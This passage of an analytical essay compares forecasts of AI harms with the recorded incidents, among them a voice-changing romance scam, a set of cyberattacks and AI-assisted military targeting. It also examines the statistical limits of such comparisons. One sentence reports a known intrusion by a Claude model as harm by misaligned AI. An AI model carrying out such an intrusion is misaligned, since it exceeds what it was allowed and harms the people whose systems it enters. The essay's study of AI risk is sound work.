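The two factors are better at predicting which harms become common. In September 2026, Taipei prosecutors indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least $28 million from more than 20,000 victims. The total is more than Arup lost, but the average is about $1,400 per victim, so the scam meets the $10 million level only if thousands of thefts count as one event.

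No loss above $1 billion has a well-established AI cause. The OECD's monitor lists Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement as an incident, but people at the company chose to copy the books. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on one day in February 2023 after its chatbot Bard made a mistake in an advertisement. Investors were also worried about competition from Microsoft, so it's hard to say how much of the fall the mistake caused. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from welfare recipients, but it used simple averaging instead of AI.

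AI-assisted cyberattacks have recently become more disruptive. In early December the OECD's monitor listed a breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organizations and led to temporary shutdowns of public services. It also mentioned an attack that had disrupted British welfare and pension payments. Neither entry gives a loss near $1 billion.

### Fifty deaths

An Israeli airstrike on Jabalia in Gaza on October 31, 2023 is an earlier candidate than Minab. Officials told the New York Times in 2025 that Israel had used an AI audio tool to help locate the Hamas commander it was targeting. The research group Airwars counted more than 125 civilian deaths. The tool may have made the strike possible that day, but people chose to bomb a crowded neighborhood, and Israel might eventually have found the commander through other intelligence.

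If either strike counts, military AI caused the first disaster at this level. The LEAP panel had ranked military systems behind infrastructure errors and cyberattacks. The small number of armed forces and the cost of their weapons would also have suggested a later date, but intent to kill, weak outside oversight and the number of people one strike can kill would all have suggested an earlier one.

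The answer changes under other definitions. MIT's data includes the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, although the software involved was conventional. An earlier candidate is the mass killing of Rohingya in Myanmar in 2017. Amnesty International has argued that Facebook's recommendation algorithms helped spread the hatred behind it, but the killing involved many separate attacks, and AI's influence was at most indirect.

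The expectation that misuse comes before harm by misaligned AI matches the record better, at least for small harms. The 2020 voice-cloning fraud came about six years before the first known intrusion by a Claude model. Accidents came before both. There is no publicly known AI-assisted biological attack, which is consistent with forecasts that biological harm would come later.

### Limits of the test

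The absence of a large disaster in some domains is weak evidence, because little time has passed. The LEAP experts' forecast implies 0.035 disasters a year, which would give an 87% chance of none in the four years since ChatGPT's release. Even at five times that rate, the chance of none would be about 50%.

The early small harms may also be a poor guide to later disasters. Fraud is the most frequently recorded harm, but it consists mostly of separate thefts, each far too small to be a disaster.

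A more serious difficulty is that forecasters already knew about many of these events when they chose the factors. With seven factors, it is also easy to find one that fits. If each factor independently had a 50% chance of appearing to fit an event, at least one would fit 99% of the time. Weak regulation fits the Uber case but scale doesn't, and nobody had said beforehand which should matter more. A fair test would require forecasters to publish how much weight they give each factor before the next event.

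Companies' financial filings avoid some of this problem because they predate the incidents. In 45% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could check, the company had already listed that kind of harm as a risk. The share was 67% for system failures but only 2% for harms to public information, democracy and the distribution of power. American law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors, so they may have foreseen harms in the second group without listing them.

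Safeguards could also have prevented some of the harms that people forecast. A database would contain the same ten incidents if ten attacks were attempted without safeguards or if 100 were attempted and safeguards blocked 90% of them. The lack of AI-assisted biological attacks could therefore mean that the danger was small or that developers' safeguards worked. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need developers' records of blocked requests and some way to tell which users would have gone on to attack.
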